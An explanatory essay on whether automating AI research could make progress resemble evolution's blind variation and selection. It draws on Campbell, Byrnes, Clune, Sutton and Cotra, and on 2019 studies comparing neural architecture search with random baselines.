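# Automated AI research as a possible return to blind search

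## What does it mean to call a search blind, and what would AI research be returning to?

Automated AI research uses computer programs, many of them AI systems, to do work that AI researchers used to do by hand, such as choosing the layout of a neural network, rewriting the code that trains it, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Most of these programs work by search. They generate many variants of a design, test each one and keep those that score best. Biological evolution also works by variation and selection. As people hand AI research over to these programs, it could come to advance as evolution did, by trial and without understanding.

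Evolution produced the human brain without foresight. On the standard modern account, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, mutations are copying errors, organisms do not choose which ones they carry, and the environment eliminates the unfit. In AI, by contrast, people had directly invented, understood and programmed every well-known learning algorithm when Byrnes (2021) wrote *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, which observed that engineers therefore played the role that evolution played for the brain. Those engineers also used trial and error, but they combined it with attempts to work out the principles. Automation makes this contrast less certain because it moves the trial and error, and more and more of the choice of what to try, from engineers to programs. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement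 in AI*, a survey of systems that improve AI systems, report that large models have made automated experiments and program revision practical, but that existing studies do not yet establish self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

### The parts of a search

Suppose a program trains a neural network to recognise images and has ten settings, such as the number of layers in the network and the size of each correction during training, each with ten possible values. The *search space*, the set of all designs a search can produce, then holds 10^10 (ten billion) versions of the program, each called a *candidate*. The *proposer*, which may be random edits, a language model or a person, generates new candidates. The *evaluator* is the automatic test that scores each candidate, here by training the network and counting how many unfamiliar images the network labels correctly. Principia Cybernetica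 Web's *The trial-and-error method* notes that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, called this arrangement "generate and test". The term does not specify how much information the proposer has to guide its choices.

*Cumulative selection* means keeping the best candidates of one round as the starting points of the next. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, liken variation with selective retention to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. A simplified version of the example shows how much cumulative selection helps. In this version, exactly one value of each setting is right, and each right value adds one point to the score. Independent random draws hit the perfect candidate once in ten billion tries on average.

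A search could instead start with every setting wrong, change one setting at random, and keep the change unless the score falls. While k settings remain wrong, a random edit lands on one of them with probability k/10 and gives it the right value with probability 1/9, so the next point takes 90/k edits on average. Summing from k = 10 down to k = 1 gives 90 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 264 edits. The proposer has no more information than before. The search is faster because the evaluator gives credit for partial success and the search retains those gains. If the score stayed at zero until all ten settings were right, there would be no partial gains to retain, and the advantage would vanish.

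Biologists faced the same difficulty in explaining wings. Stein and Lipton (1989) argue in *Where Guesses Come From* that all the necessary mutations were extremely unlikely to occur together, so the intermediate structures must have had some use of their own. A half-wing cannot lift a bird, but it may have helped to trap insects.

### Campbell's "blind variation"

The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the word "blind" to this discussion in a 1960 article on creative thought. He argued that blind variation and selective retention is "fundamental to all inductive achievements", as quoted in Cziko's *Without Miracles*, a book on selection theories of knowledge. The thesis covers a scientist's new hypothesis as well as a new species. According to *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022), Campbell gave examples of blind variation but no exact definition,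 and never required the variations to be random. A program that works through all ten billion candidates in numerical order is therefore also searching blindly, because the order has nothing to do with which candidates will succeed.

*La epistemología evolutiva en la obra de Donald T. Campbell* (Lamas and Dressino, 2000) reproduces a passage in which Campbell names three connotations of "blind". First, variations are independent of the environmental conditions in which they occur. Second, trials are uncorrelated with the solution, so a correct trial is no more likely at one point in the series than at another, nor more likely than an incorrect one. Third, a new trial does not correct the previous one by using the direction of its error.

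The middle condition is worded too strongly. It suggests that all trials must be equally likely, and Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, points out that even genetic mutation fails that test: some regions of a genome mutate more often than others, and ultraviolet light or chemicals can raise the rate. Blindness depends instead on why some variants arise more often. Kronfeldner uses a definition from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Let u be the probability that gene variant A mutates into a, and v the probability of the reverse. Mutation is directed if u > v *and* u exceeds v because a is fitter than A. A proposer that favors some variants for any other reason is still blind. For example, a random generator that picks small networks nine times out of ten is blind as long as the preference does not stem from small networks scoring well.

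Blindness in this sense is a much weaker condition than uniform randomness. Campbell later loosened it further and tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified", meaning that nobody knows beforehand whether the variation is any good. Kronfeldner places the two readings on a scale of how strongly the factors that produce variants are coupled to the factors that select them. "Undirected" covers only zero coupling, while "unjustified" covers every level below 100 per cent.

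If every trial with an uncertain outcome is blind, then human research has always been blind and automation cannot return it to blind search. The stricter reading leaves open whether automation could do so. On that reading, a *blind search* is one whose proposer has no information about which changes are likely to succeed, so that only testing separates good changes from bad ones. A proposer may also have partial information. Simonton measures this by how far the creator knows an idea's usefulness in advance, from 0 for ignorance to 1 for full expertise. When James Watson was fitting models of the four DNA bases together, he knew that one of four combinations had to work, which gives each combination a value of about 1/4.

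Stein and Lipton defend Campbell with a different argument. They grant that scientists' guesses are guided, for instance when a chemist explains a puzzling compound by analogy with similar ones. But they argue that the rules of thumb guiding these guesses are mostly survivors of earlier, largely blind trials. They may well be right about where the chemist's knowledge came from, but the chemist's present search is still not blind, because the analogy reduces the number of compounds and explanations to test.

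### From random draws to theory

Searches can be ordered by how much information the proposer has. The right-hand column below shows each kind of search applied to the simplified ten-setting program.

| Kind of search | What shapes the next candidate | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random sampling | Nothing; earlier results have no influence | About 10 billion on average |
| Random edits with cumulative selection | The best candidates so far, changed at random | About 264 on average |
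| Informed edits with selection | The best candidates so far, plus evidence about which changes are likely to help | About 90 on average, or at most 40, depending on the evidence |
| Design from a theory | A theory from which the answer follows | 1, as a check |

Random sampling and random edits are both blind, even though they require very different amounts of computation. With random edits, the only record of earlier trials is the candidate that selection kept, and the choice of the next edit does not depend on it.

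The two figures for informed edits, 90 and 40 tries, depend on what evidence the proposer has. If the proposer can tell which settings are still wrong but must guess their values, each setting takes nine tries on average, so ten settings take 90. If each test also shows whether a value was too high or too low, the proposer can halve the remaining range each time and find any one of ten values in at most four tries, so ten settings taken in turn need at most 40. Campbell did not count a search as blind if it used the direction of error in this way.

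At the opposite end from blind search, theory supplies the solution and testing guards against slips. In Simonton's example, a mathematician who plugs the coefficients into the quadratic formula knows before checking that the roots will be correct.

Knowledge that narrows a search can also exclude useful results. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), a blog post on how to read Campbell, quotes his discussion of Simon's Logic Theorist, an early program that searched for proofs in logic. The program kept any transformation that made a formula more similar to the desired result and dropped the others. Campbell called such a rule "already achieved wisdom" and a partial truth. It greatly shrinks the search, but it also rules out every proof that has to begin by moving away from the goal. A blind proposer wastes most of its trials but doesn't rule out these proofs. Simonton makes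 the same point about idle tinkering, where ignorance keeps people from filtering out a useful oddity.

### Training, design and research

People who compare AI with evolution often run together three different levels. The lowest is the training of a single model. Gradient descent, the usual method, calculates for each of the network's numerical weights which direction of change would reduce the error, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. It is not blind, since it uses the direction of error for every weight at once. (In the ten-setting program, a test that showed the direction for all ten settings together would cut the search from 40 tries to four.)

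The level above training is the design of the learning algorithm, the code that lays out the network and determines how training changes it. Byrnes compares this code to the genome, training to learning within a lifetime, and the trained system to the way an adult thinks and acts. The top level is the research process, which produces these designs as evolution did for brains. In research, somebody or something picks a problem, tries methods and decides which to keep.

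Gradient descent finds a network's weights by using information about error, and people wrote the algorithm, so the fact that nobody chose the weights doesn't make AI a product of blind search. A return to blind search would have to happen at a different level, either in the design of learning algorithms or in the research process. Neural architecture search (automatic search over network layouts), AutoML (the wider automation of choices in machine learning) and AI agents that run experiments affect those levels.

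### Blind is not the same as illegible

The second half of the worry about automated research is that people will be unable to follow it. *Legibility* has four parts: whether people can read a result, explain why it works, retrace how it was found and predict what comes next. Concern about explaining why a result works is as old as the field. When Turing (1950) defined which machines should count in his test of machine intelligence, he wanted to allow for engineers who build a machine that works but cannot satisfactorily describe its operation because their method was "largely experimental".

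Turing's remark links experiment with poor understanding, and the two often go together. Simonton describes the "lucky guess", such as a familiar catalyst that turns out to work in a new reaction although no one has a sound reason why it should. But a blind search can also produce a result that people understand. Imagine a program that strings algebraic symbols together at random and tests each string on thousands of quadratic equations. If it ever finds the quadratic formula, the result fits on one line and any algebra textbook explains it. Conversely, an AI researcher with an excellent theory might design a learning algorithm at the first attempt, without any blind search, and leave people with a hundred thousand lines of code based on concepts that none of them have.

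A blind search can even be easier to retrace. Stein and Lipton borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a con man writes to a list of gamblers, predicting to half of them that a team will win and to the other half that it will lose. He then drops those who got the wrong prediction and repeats the trick with the rest. If he starts with 1,024 gamblers, after five rounds 32 of them have seen five correct predictions in a row and believe he can foresee results. Stein and Lipton argue that scientific failures can be hidden in a similar way when a researcher forgets discarded ideas, or finds a theory by luck and later supplies reasons for colleagues. A program that logs every candidate and score leaves a fuller record, though it may contain millions of entries and no reasons.

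Similarly, nobody can predict which random edit to the ten-setting program will gain the next point, but it is easy to calculate how many edits that will take on average.

### Takeoff

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It is continuous if progress follows earlier trends, however steep, and discontinuous if progress jumps above them. Forecasters disagree about which precedent to trust. Human abilities appeared abruptly on the timescale of evolution, and some expect AI to repeat the pattern. Others reply that evolution was not selecting for technological skill during most of that history, whereas engineers aim at useful ability throughout, so AI should improve through many modest gains, as ordinary technologies do. Automated research matters here because it could make AI development more like evolution. But a search's blindness does not determine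 its speed. Random sampling and random edits are equally blind, yet in the ten-setting program random sampling takes about 38 million times as many tests.

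## Why did some expect people, not automated searches, to design learning algorithms?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* because people in the field often assumed that AI would come about much as the brain did. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn and reason roughly as widely as a person. Byrnes expected people to keep designing learning algorithms themselves, with automated search in a supporting role.

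### The three conditions

When a program learns to play Pac-Man, two algorithms are at work. The inner algorithm takes in the pixels on the screen and puts out moves. The outer algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, edits the inner one so that it plays better. Evolution has the same two layers, since natural selection edits the genome and the genome builds a brain. Byrnes accepted this parallel, but held that AI development would resemble evolution only if it met three conditions:

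- Outer and inner: people write an outer algorithm, which runs an automated search for an inner one.
- The outer algorithm as lead designer: the search does most of the real design work, and people who look at the result cannot tell how it works or why it learns anything.
- The inner algorithm as the AGI: the finished inner algorithm can work on a new problem without the outer one running. (A person facing a hard question does not need several generations of descendants to answer it.)

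He thought AGI might well meet two of these conditions, but not all three. He doubted the last because an AGI would probably keep learning as it worked, as people do, which would make the outer algorithm part of the AGI.

The condition about the lead designer excludes neural architecture search and the search for hyperparameters, the settings that people normally fix before training. In the ten-setting program, for example, choosing one candidate out of ten billion supplies about 33 bits of information, or 33 yes-or-no answers, while people wrote all the code around the settings and know what each setting does. Byrnes expected such searches to contribute to AGI because trial and error is often the easiest way to resolve the trade-offs that settings involve. His test therefore differs from the test for blindness. A random search over ten settings is completely blind, but it is not evolution-like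 in his sense because it contributes so little of the design.

### Why people would do the designing

One of Byrnes's reasons was the track record of human design. Engineers who wanted a wing-flapping machine studied birds and aerodynamics and tested prototypes, rather than breeding simulated flyers over many generations. People had developed learning algorithms in a similar way. A commenter replied that machine learning differs from aircraft design because it already depends on enormous automated searches, namely training runs, and Byrnes conceded that such precedents are limited evidence.

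He also suggested a general rule that automated design suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier, for example, can label thousands of pictures a second and has to capture details such as the shapes and colors of trucks. A learning algorithm meets neither condition, because it may occupy a supercomputer for weeks and it works by a few simple principles, such as that something seen once is likely to turn up again.

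A search learns only from scores, so the time each run takes matters. Byrnes guessed that an early AGI algorithm would need weeks or months, possibly more than a year, to build a common-sense picture of the world from nothing, and an evolution-like search would have to wait that long for each result. He estimated that such a search could gather dozens of bits of information. Running many candidates in parallel does not help much, because picking the best of 1,024 supplies at most 10 bits (2^10 = 1,024). Ten years of monthly rounds would then supply at most 1,200 bits, or about two lines of text. Rather than wait for that, programmers would inspect each result, form a hypothesis and run small tests. They could save time by carrying the system's knowledge over from one version to the next, but they would then have to design the structure that stores it themselves.

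This calculation depends on how long each test takes. If a one-minute test on a tiny model predicted what works at full scale, a search could run about 43,000 rounds in a month instead of one.

Byrnes's remaining reason was efficiency. Computer chips have fast built-in operations for comparing numbers and for storing and fetching data. A programmer who knows that an algorithm has to sort a list will use them. A search over large neural networks might also find a network that sorts, but the network would do it by multiplying matrices, because that is mostly what networks do. No compiler (the software that turns code into machine instructions) could recognise the hidden sorting and replace it with something faster. Byrnes expected this to slow the result down by orders of magnitude, in addition to the computation needed for the search. A commenter estimated the slowdown at well under tenfold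 for nearly any useful algorithm, if designers chose a network layout to suit the hardware. Neither had measurements. The argument applies to searches over network weights. Byrnes granted that a search over machine instructions would avoid the problem, though he did not think it feasible. Systems that search over ordinary source code also avoid it, since a compiler treats their output like any other program.

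Commenters also questioned whether people had invented every learning algorithm. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could read a thousand-word article and then answer questions about it, and gradient descent had produced that ability without anyone designing it. Byrnes agreed that this was a kind of learning, but doubted that a model with fixed weights could keep building new ideas on earlier ones. The commenters' objection is stronger now, because AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, generally with no change to their weights during the task. But the objection concerns the training of a model, and does not show that a search can replace the people who write the training code.

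### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Two years before Byrnes's post, *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) made nearly the opposite case. Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs, called the usual way of doing AI research the manual path. Researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence, such as a type of layer or a form of memory, one at a time, and eventually somebody has to combine dozens or hundreds of them into one machine. Clune thought combining them would be extraordinarily hard, because a block that works well with some blocks may fail with others. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would learn both the blocks and how to combine them. It would search for network architectures and learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which its agents learn.

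The environments are meant to solve a scoring problem. Clune borrows an example from the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. Nobody could breed bacteria into intelligent beings by selecting those that do best on IQ tests, because every bacterium would score zero. The ten-setting program has the same problem if it scores zero until all ten settings are right. POET, a system Clune built with colleagues, gets around this by producing gradually harder tasks. It pairs simulated walking robots with obstacle courses, makes new courses by slightly altering old ones, and discards courses that are too hard for every robot or too easy. Sometimes a robot trained on one course does better on a second course than the robot stuck there, and replaces it.

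Clune's main evidence was the history of computer vision. Programmers first wrote vision systems by hand. They then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm combine them, and from about 2012 they let networks learn the whole system from data. Clune expected learning to replace the hand design of machine learning methods in the same way, and noted that architecture search had just set records on two standard image benchmarks. His other main evidence was evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence. But in the vision example, learned features replaced hand-made ones while people still designed the algorithms that learned them, which is the distinction Byrnes drew.

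Clune thought an AI-GA only somewhat more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first. He conceded that the manual path uses computation more efficiently and that the computation an AI-GA needs might not arrive in time. Researchers would also still have to supply some ingredients, such as the kinds of artificial neuron. He objected to calling the idea an evolutionary approach, since the outer search could use gradients or a statistical model of past scores. Such methods use information about which changes are likely to help, so an AI-GA could design AI without searching blindly. He expected it to produce a large black box that people would struggle to understand. He also thought it possible, though unlikely soon, that combining the right ingredients would cause a sudden jump in ability.

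### The bitter lesson

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that it attacked a straw man. The commenter cited Clune, the "bitter lesson", and several attempts to evolve learning algorithms, including AutoML-Zero, a search that builds them from basic mathematical operations.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing amounts of computation eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge (*The Bitter Lesson*, 2019). The chess program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 depended on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. According to Sutton, built-in knowledge always helps in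 the short term, but progress then levels off, while computation keeps getting cheaper.

Byrnes saw no conflict between Sutton's essay and his own view. He read it as advice against writing facts about the world into a program, such as the value of a queen in chess, and pointed out that its success stories are all learning algorithms that people wrote. (The chess program is a partial exception because it learned little, but people wrote its search too.) Sutton's wording mostly supports this reading. He wants researchers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity, and he mentions that modern vision networks still use convolution, which people designed. But his economic argument also applies to searching for learning algorithms, which gets cheaper if computation does, and Clune cites him for that reason.

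The reader's most specific counterexample was a 2021 search by John Co-Reyes and colleagues for reinforcement learning algorithms. It found temporal-difference learning, a standard method that adjusts each prediction to fit the predictions that follow it. Byrnes answered that the search had chosen only the loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces. He estimated that this choice amounted to at most 104 bits, in a program that would probably contain thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also designed their search space to be broad enough to include known algorithms.

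Still, 104 bits corresponds to 2^104, or about 2 × 10^31, candidates, far too many to test one by one. The example shows that a search can reach an important learning rule, although people had already invented this one and made sure the search could express it. Later searches produced new rules, including Lion and DiscoRL.

### What repeating evolution would cost

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put a number on the most extreme form of automated search. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic impact on the scale of the industrial revolution.) Ajeya Cotra's "evolution anchor" is the total computation in all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that at any moment about 10^21 ancestors were alive, and that the average one had a nervous system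 like a nematode worm's, performing about 10^4 operations a second. That gives

10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations.

By comparison, the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* puts one 2026 frontier training run, probably that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27 operations. On Cotra's figures, evolution used that much computation about every two minutes, and its total of 10^41 operations equals about 77 trillion such runs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the computation available for training has been growing about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a training run would match evolution's total in about 25 years, if the growth could last that long.

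The anchor could be too low or too high. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that it counts the neurons but leaves out the world they responded to, which a simulation would also have to compute. The extra computation could be trivial for a world as simple as a video game's or enormous for a realistic planet. Cotra noted, however, that engineers could use smaller populations and cleaner tests than nature did. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 operations to train, equivalent to less than a second of evolution. This suggests that 10^41 is a poor guide to how much computation a search would need if it started from what engineers already know. Cotra gave the anchor only a tenth of the weight in the final forecast.

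The practical disagreement is over much smaller amounts of computation. A commenter on Byrnes's post raised the estimate for a fully automated approach from about 10^28 to 10^33 operations because of the slow progress in learning to learn. Those figures are about eight times and 770,000 times the estimated computation for the 2026 training run.

### Testable premises

Whether a search over learning algorithms is feasible depends on how much computation each test takes and how many tests are needed. Some human inventions took very little computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that developing FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out a central operation in language models, took 6.2 × 10^20 operations. The estimated 2026 training run would use as much computation as about two million projects of that size. But people guided the trials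 behind FlashAttention, and a blind search would probably need many more. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that using computation for one large training run produces more capability than using it for millions of tiny runs with slightly different architectures.

A search might find nothing important even with enough compute to run it. A record benchmark score is not enough to show that the search made an important discovery, because people may have already filled the search space with good designs. A fair test compares the search with random sampling from the same space, then tries the winning algorithm on tasks that were not used to select it.

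Byrnes's argument from information also assumes that a search gets all its information from its scores. A language model trained on textbooks and other people's code starts with a great deal of information, so slow tests no longer rule out automated design. If the model forms hypotheses and tests them, it is closer to the engineers in Byrnes's account than to evolution. Yet it could write a learning algorithm that no person understands, which would meet his second condition without anything resembling natural selection. Researchers can measure how much the model's knowledge contributes by replacing the model with random edits while keeping the evaluator and the number of trials the same.

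## Did neural architecture search and AutoML beat random sampling?

Between 2016 and 2019, neural architecture search (NAS) produced image classifiers that beat the best ones people had designed, using thousands of processor-days. In 2019, three research groups compared architectures found by NAS with architectures picked at random, and the random ones did almost as well.

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides NAS methods into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures, or network layouts, that a method can try. The search strategy (the proposer) picks which architecture to try next, and the performance estimation strategy (the evaluator) predicts how well it will do. The paper notes that people can shrink the search space by building in what they already know about good architectures. Much of the later argument about NAS was over how much of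 the results came from this knowledge rather than from the search.

### Learning from earlier scores

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) started the wave of research on architecture search. Its proposer was a neural network, called the controller, that generated an architecture as a series of choices, such as the number and size of the filters in each layer. The program built that network, trained it for 50 passes through the training images and measured its accuracy on 5,000 other images. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the controller in proportion to R − b, where R is the reward for the new architecture (based on its accuracy) and b is a moving average of earlier results. Choices that led to above-average scores became more likely, so the search was not blind.

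Zoph and Le's program trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and tried 12,800 architectures in total. The survey *AutoML* (2019) reports that the run took 28 days, which makes 22,400 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one GPU running for a day). The best network the program found mislabelled 3.65% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The best hand-designed network in Zoph and Le's comparison mislabelled 3.46%.

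The next step was to narrow the search. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) describes a search on CIFAR-10 for a single building block, or cell. People had decided in advance how to stack copies of the cell into a full network. The paper names this new search space, rather than the search method, as its key contribution. The resulting network, NASNet-A, took 2,000 GPU-days to find.

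### Regularized evolution

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, kept the NASNet search space and replaced the controller with random changes. A cell in this space consists of five steps. Each step takes two earlier results, applies one of eight operations to each, and adds the outputs. The method designs two kinds of cell, which gives about 3 × 10^29 ways to fill in the choices, although many of them are equivalent. The search runs as follows:

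1. Draw 100 architectures at random, train each one briefly and record its accuracy. These form the population.
2. Hold a tournament: pick 25 members of the population at random and take the most accurate as the parent.
3. Copy the parent and mutate the copy, usually by replacing one operation at random or by connecting one input to a different earlier result.
4. Train the copy, record its accuracy and add it to the population.
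5. Remove the oldest member of the population, however good it is.
6. Repeat until the program has trained 20,000 networks, then return the most accurate of them all.

Scores affect only the choice of parent. The mutations don't depend on what has worked before, so the proposer is blind and the method relies on cumulative selection. Real and colleagues describe it as "random search plus selection".

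Removing the oldest member is unusual, since most evolutionary programs remove the worst. Real and colleagues suggest that it protects the search against lucky scores. The same architecture scores a little differently each time it is trained, and one that scored well by luck could leave many descendants if it stayed in the population. When every member is soon removed, an architecture can survive only through copies that also score well when trained again. In a toy problem where noisy scores were the only difficulty, removing the oldest member worked better than removing the worst.

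Real and colleagues ran their evolutionary method, the reinforcement learning controller and random search five times each, with the same training code and 20,000 networks per run. Evolution and reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy, and both did better than random search. Evolution improved faster early on, and its networks needed less computation to run. Each experiment used 450 GPUs for about a week, or about 3,150 GPU-days. They then enlarged one evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, by hand, and it set a record of 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

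### Searching by gradient

*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) searches for architectures by gradient descent instead of testing them one at a time. It starts with a cell in which every connection carries out all eight possible operations at once and blends the results. Operation o gets the share exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α), where the α values are adjustable numbers and the sum runs over all eight operations. Because the shares vary continuously, gradient descent can adjust the α values. The program alternates between improving the network's weights on training images and improving the α values on held-out images. At the end, it keeps only the strongest operations and trains the resulting network from scratch.

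DARTS is the least blind of these methods, because it uses the gradient of the error to make every choice in the cell. It also takes far less compute. Four runs took four GPU-days, and choosing the best one took another. The resulting network had an error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10, close to that of the best evolved network, with less than a five-hundredth of the compute.

### The tests against chance

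*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes two random baselines. Random sampling draws one architecture and returns it, so its average result is the average quality of the search space. Random search draws many architectures, scores them all and returns the best. A search method has to beat random sampling to show that it improves on the average architecture, and it has to beat random search to show that it improves on trying many candidates at random.

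Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, thought that earlier comparisons had tried too few random architectures. The DARTS experiments had tried only 24 on CIFAR-10, and the experiments for a rival method, ENAS, had tried only one. Li and Talwalkar gave random search a budget similar to that of DARTS and used two ways of evaluating architectures with less compute. One was early stopping, which trains many architectures briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times longer, and repeats. With early stopping, random search evaluated more than 700 architectures on CIFAR-10.

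The other was weight sharing, which ENAS and DARTS also use. All architectures share one set of weights, and the program trains a different random architecture on each small batch of images. It can then score thousands of architectures without training each one separately. Li and Talwalkar estimate that GPU time per architecture fell from four hours with full training to 19 minutes with early stopping and less than a minute with weight sharing.

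| Search | What chooses the next candidate | GPU-days | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | A controller trained on earlier scores | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B, a variant of regularized evolution | Random changes to selected parents | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| DARTS | Gradients | 5 | 2.76% |
| Random search, early stopping | Chance | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search, weight sharing | Chance | 9.7 | 2.85% |

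The compute times for DARTS and random search are not quite comparable, because Li and Talwalkar used more compute to choose among finalists. When they ran DARTS the same way, it took 10 GPU-days and reached 2.78% error. Random search with weight sharing came within a tenth of a percentage point of that. Five more runs brought its average error to 2.92%, so the run in the table was fairly good.

The other standard benchmark, Penn Treebank, tests how well a network predicts the next word in a text. The measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between, so lower is better. Random search with weight sharing reached 55.5, the best NAS result at the time, compared with 55.7 for DARTS. A repeat with different random seeds reached only 56.5. A human-designed network scored 54.4, better than all the searches.

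Li and Talwalkar compared searches with random search, while Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used a weaker baseline, random sampling. They ran several methods ten times each, drew ten architectures at random from the same search spaces, and trained all the architectures the same way. On CIFAR-10 the random architectures averaged 96.48% accuracy. DARTS averaged 96.62%, ENAS 96.76%, and NAO, which trains a model to predict scores, 96.86%. BayesNAS averaged 95.99%, below the random architectures. On Penn Treebank only ENAS had a better average than the random architectures, and the difference was well within the noise.

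Yu and colleagues concluded that the methods perform similarly to random selection, which fairly describes the size of the gains. But their own statistical tests show that ENAS and NAO did beat random selection on CIFAR-10, by less than half a percentage point.

Yu and colleagues checked whether better architectures existed using NASBench-101, a published table of results for 423,624 small image networks. The best architecture from ten runs of ENAS ranked 96,939th. A random search that drew ten architectures and kept the best would usually have beaten it, because the chance that all ten would rank worse is (1 − 96,939/423,624)^10, or about 7%.

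The cause was weight sharing, which saves compute but ranked the architectures inaccurately. Yu and colleagues compared its ranking with the ranking after full, separate training, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The agreement was 0.195 for these image networks and −0.004 for a small set of language networks. The search methods could learn which architectures were good when they were given the true scores instead. ENAS's chance of beating ten random draws then rose from 7% to 90%, and NAO's rose from 62% to 92%.

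### What people had already built in

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested eight search methods on five image datasets. For each combination of method and dataset, they trained eight searched architectures and eight random ones from the same search space. The searched architectures had lower average accuracy in 13 of the 40 cases, and only one method beat the random average on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, which the methods' developers had used for tuning, the largest gain was 0.69 percentage points.

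Yang and colleagues then trained eight random architectures from the DARTS search space with each of ten recipes, from a plain one to one with every common trick, such as longer training and automatic distortion of the images. Accuracy differed by more than three percentage points between recipes. With the best recipe, one of the eight architectures reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record at the time.

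Published results for NASNet-A show the same effect. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 3.41% in the comparison by Real and colleagues and 2.65% in the one by Liu and colleagues, for models of the same size. The second result used cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. This improvement, with no change in architecture, was larger than any that Yang and colleagues found from search on that dataset.

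The search space left little room for improvement. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space, and their accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. Even a deliberately poor set of operations lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points. The number of cells, which people choose, made a bigger difference. Retraining the same architectures with a different random seed changed their accuracy by 0.13 points on average and reshuffled their ranking, so the architecture a search selected depended partly on luck.

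The ten-setting program from earlier shows why random sampling does well in such a space. If only two of the ten settings affect the score, independent random draws get both right once in 100 tries on average. Random edits with cumulative selection, starting from two wrong values, take 90/2 + 90/1 = 135 tries, because most edits change settings that don't matter. If three settings matter, random draws need 1,000 tries and random edits 165. If all ten matter, the figures are ten billion and 264. Selection therefore beats random draws only when good candidates are rare. The survey *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) similarly explains that random search still often matches more elaborate methods on a fixed budget because performance usually depends on only a few of the choices.

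Random search did not always win. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that on NASBench-101, random search averaged 93.66% accuracy after training 2,000 networks, while picking the network with the best validation score in the whole benchmark would have given 94.18%. Real and colleagues had also found that evolution did better than random search in their five-run comparison. The evidence from 2019 supports the narrower conclusion that search was adding fractions of a percentage point to designs that owed most of their quality to people.

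This fits Byrnes's view that architecture search belongs with tuning settings. The searches chose among layers people had invented, within a frame people had designed, and gradient descent, also a human invention, trained the resulting networks.

### AutoML-Zero

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, observed that earlier search spaces were "dense with good solutions", which made the search method unimportant. They built a space where good solutions were very rare. Each candidate is a whole learning algorithm, written as a program in three parts. *Setup* prepares the memory, *Predict* turns an input into an answer, and *Learn* can update the memory after the program receives the correct answer. The programs use 65 basic operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The researchers left out derivatives, so a program that learns by gradient descent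 must compute the gradient from simpler operations.

The search is regularized evolution again, with programs in place of architectures. A mutation inserts or removes an instruction, changes one of its inputs, outputs or constants, or randomizes an entire part of the program. Testing had to be fast, and one ordinary processor core tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, whereas each candidate in the AmoebaNet search had taken nearly four GPU-hours on average. The researchers reached this speed by using tiny tasks, stopping weak programs early and recognising programs that behave identically. This speed avoids the long waits in Byrnes's argument about slow tests, but only for very small learning problems.

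To measure how rare good programs are, Real and colleagues first ran a long random search. In the simplest task, the correct answer was a weighted sum of eight input numbers, and a program was acceptable if it had a lower error than a standard hand-written method. About one random program in 10 million was acceptable, even though the researchers had made the task easier by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the program at the right length. Evolution found acceptable programs five times as efficiently as random search.

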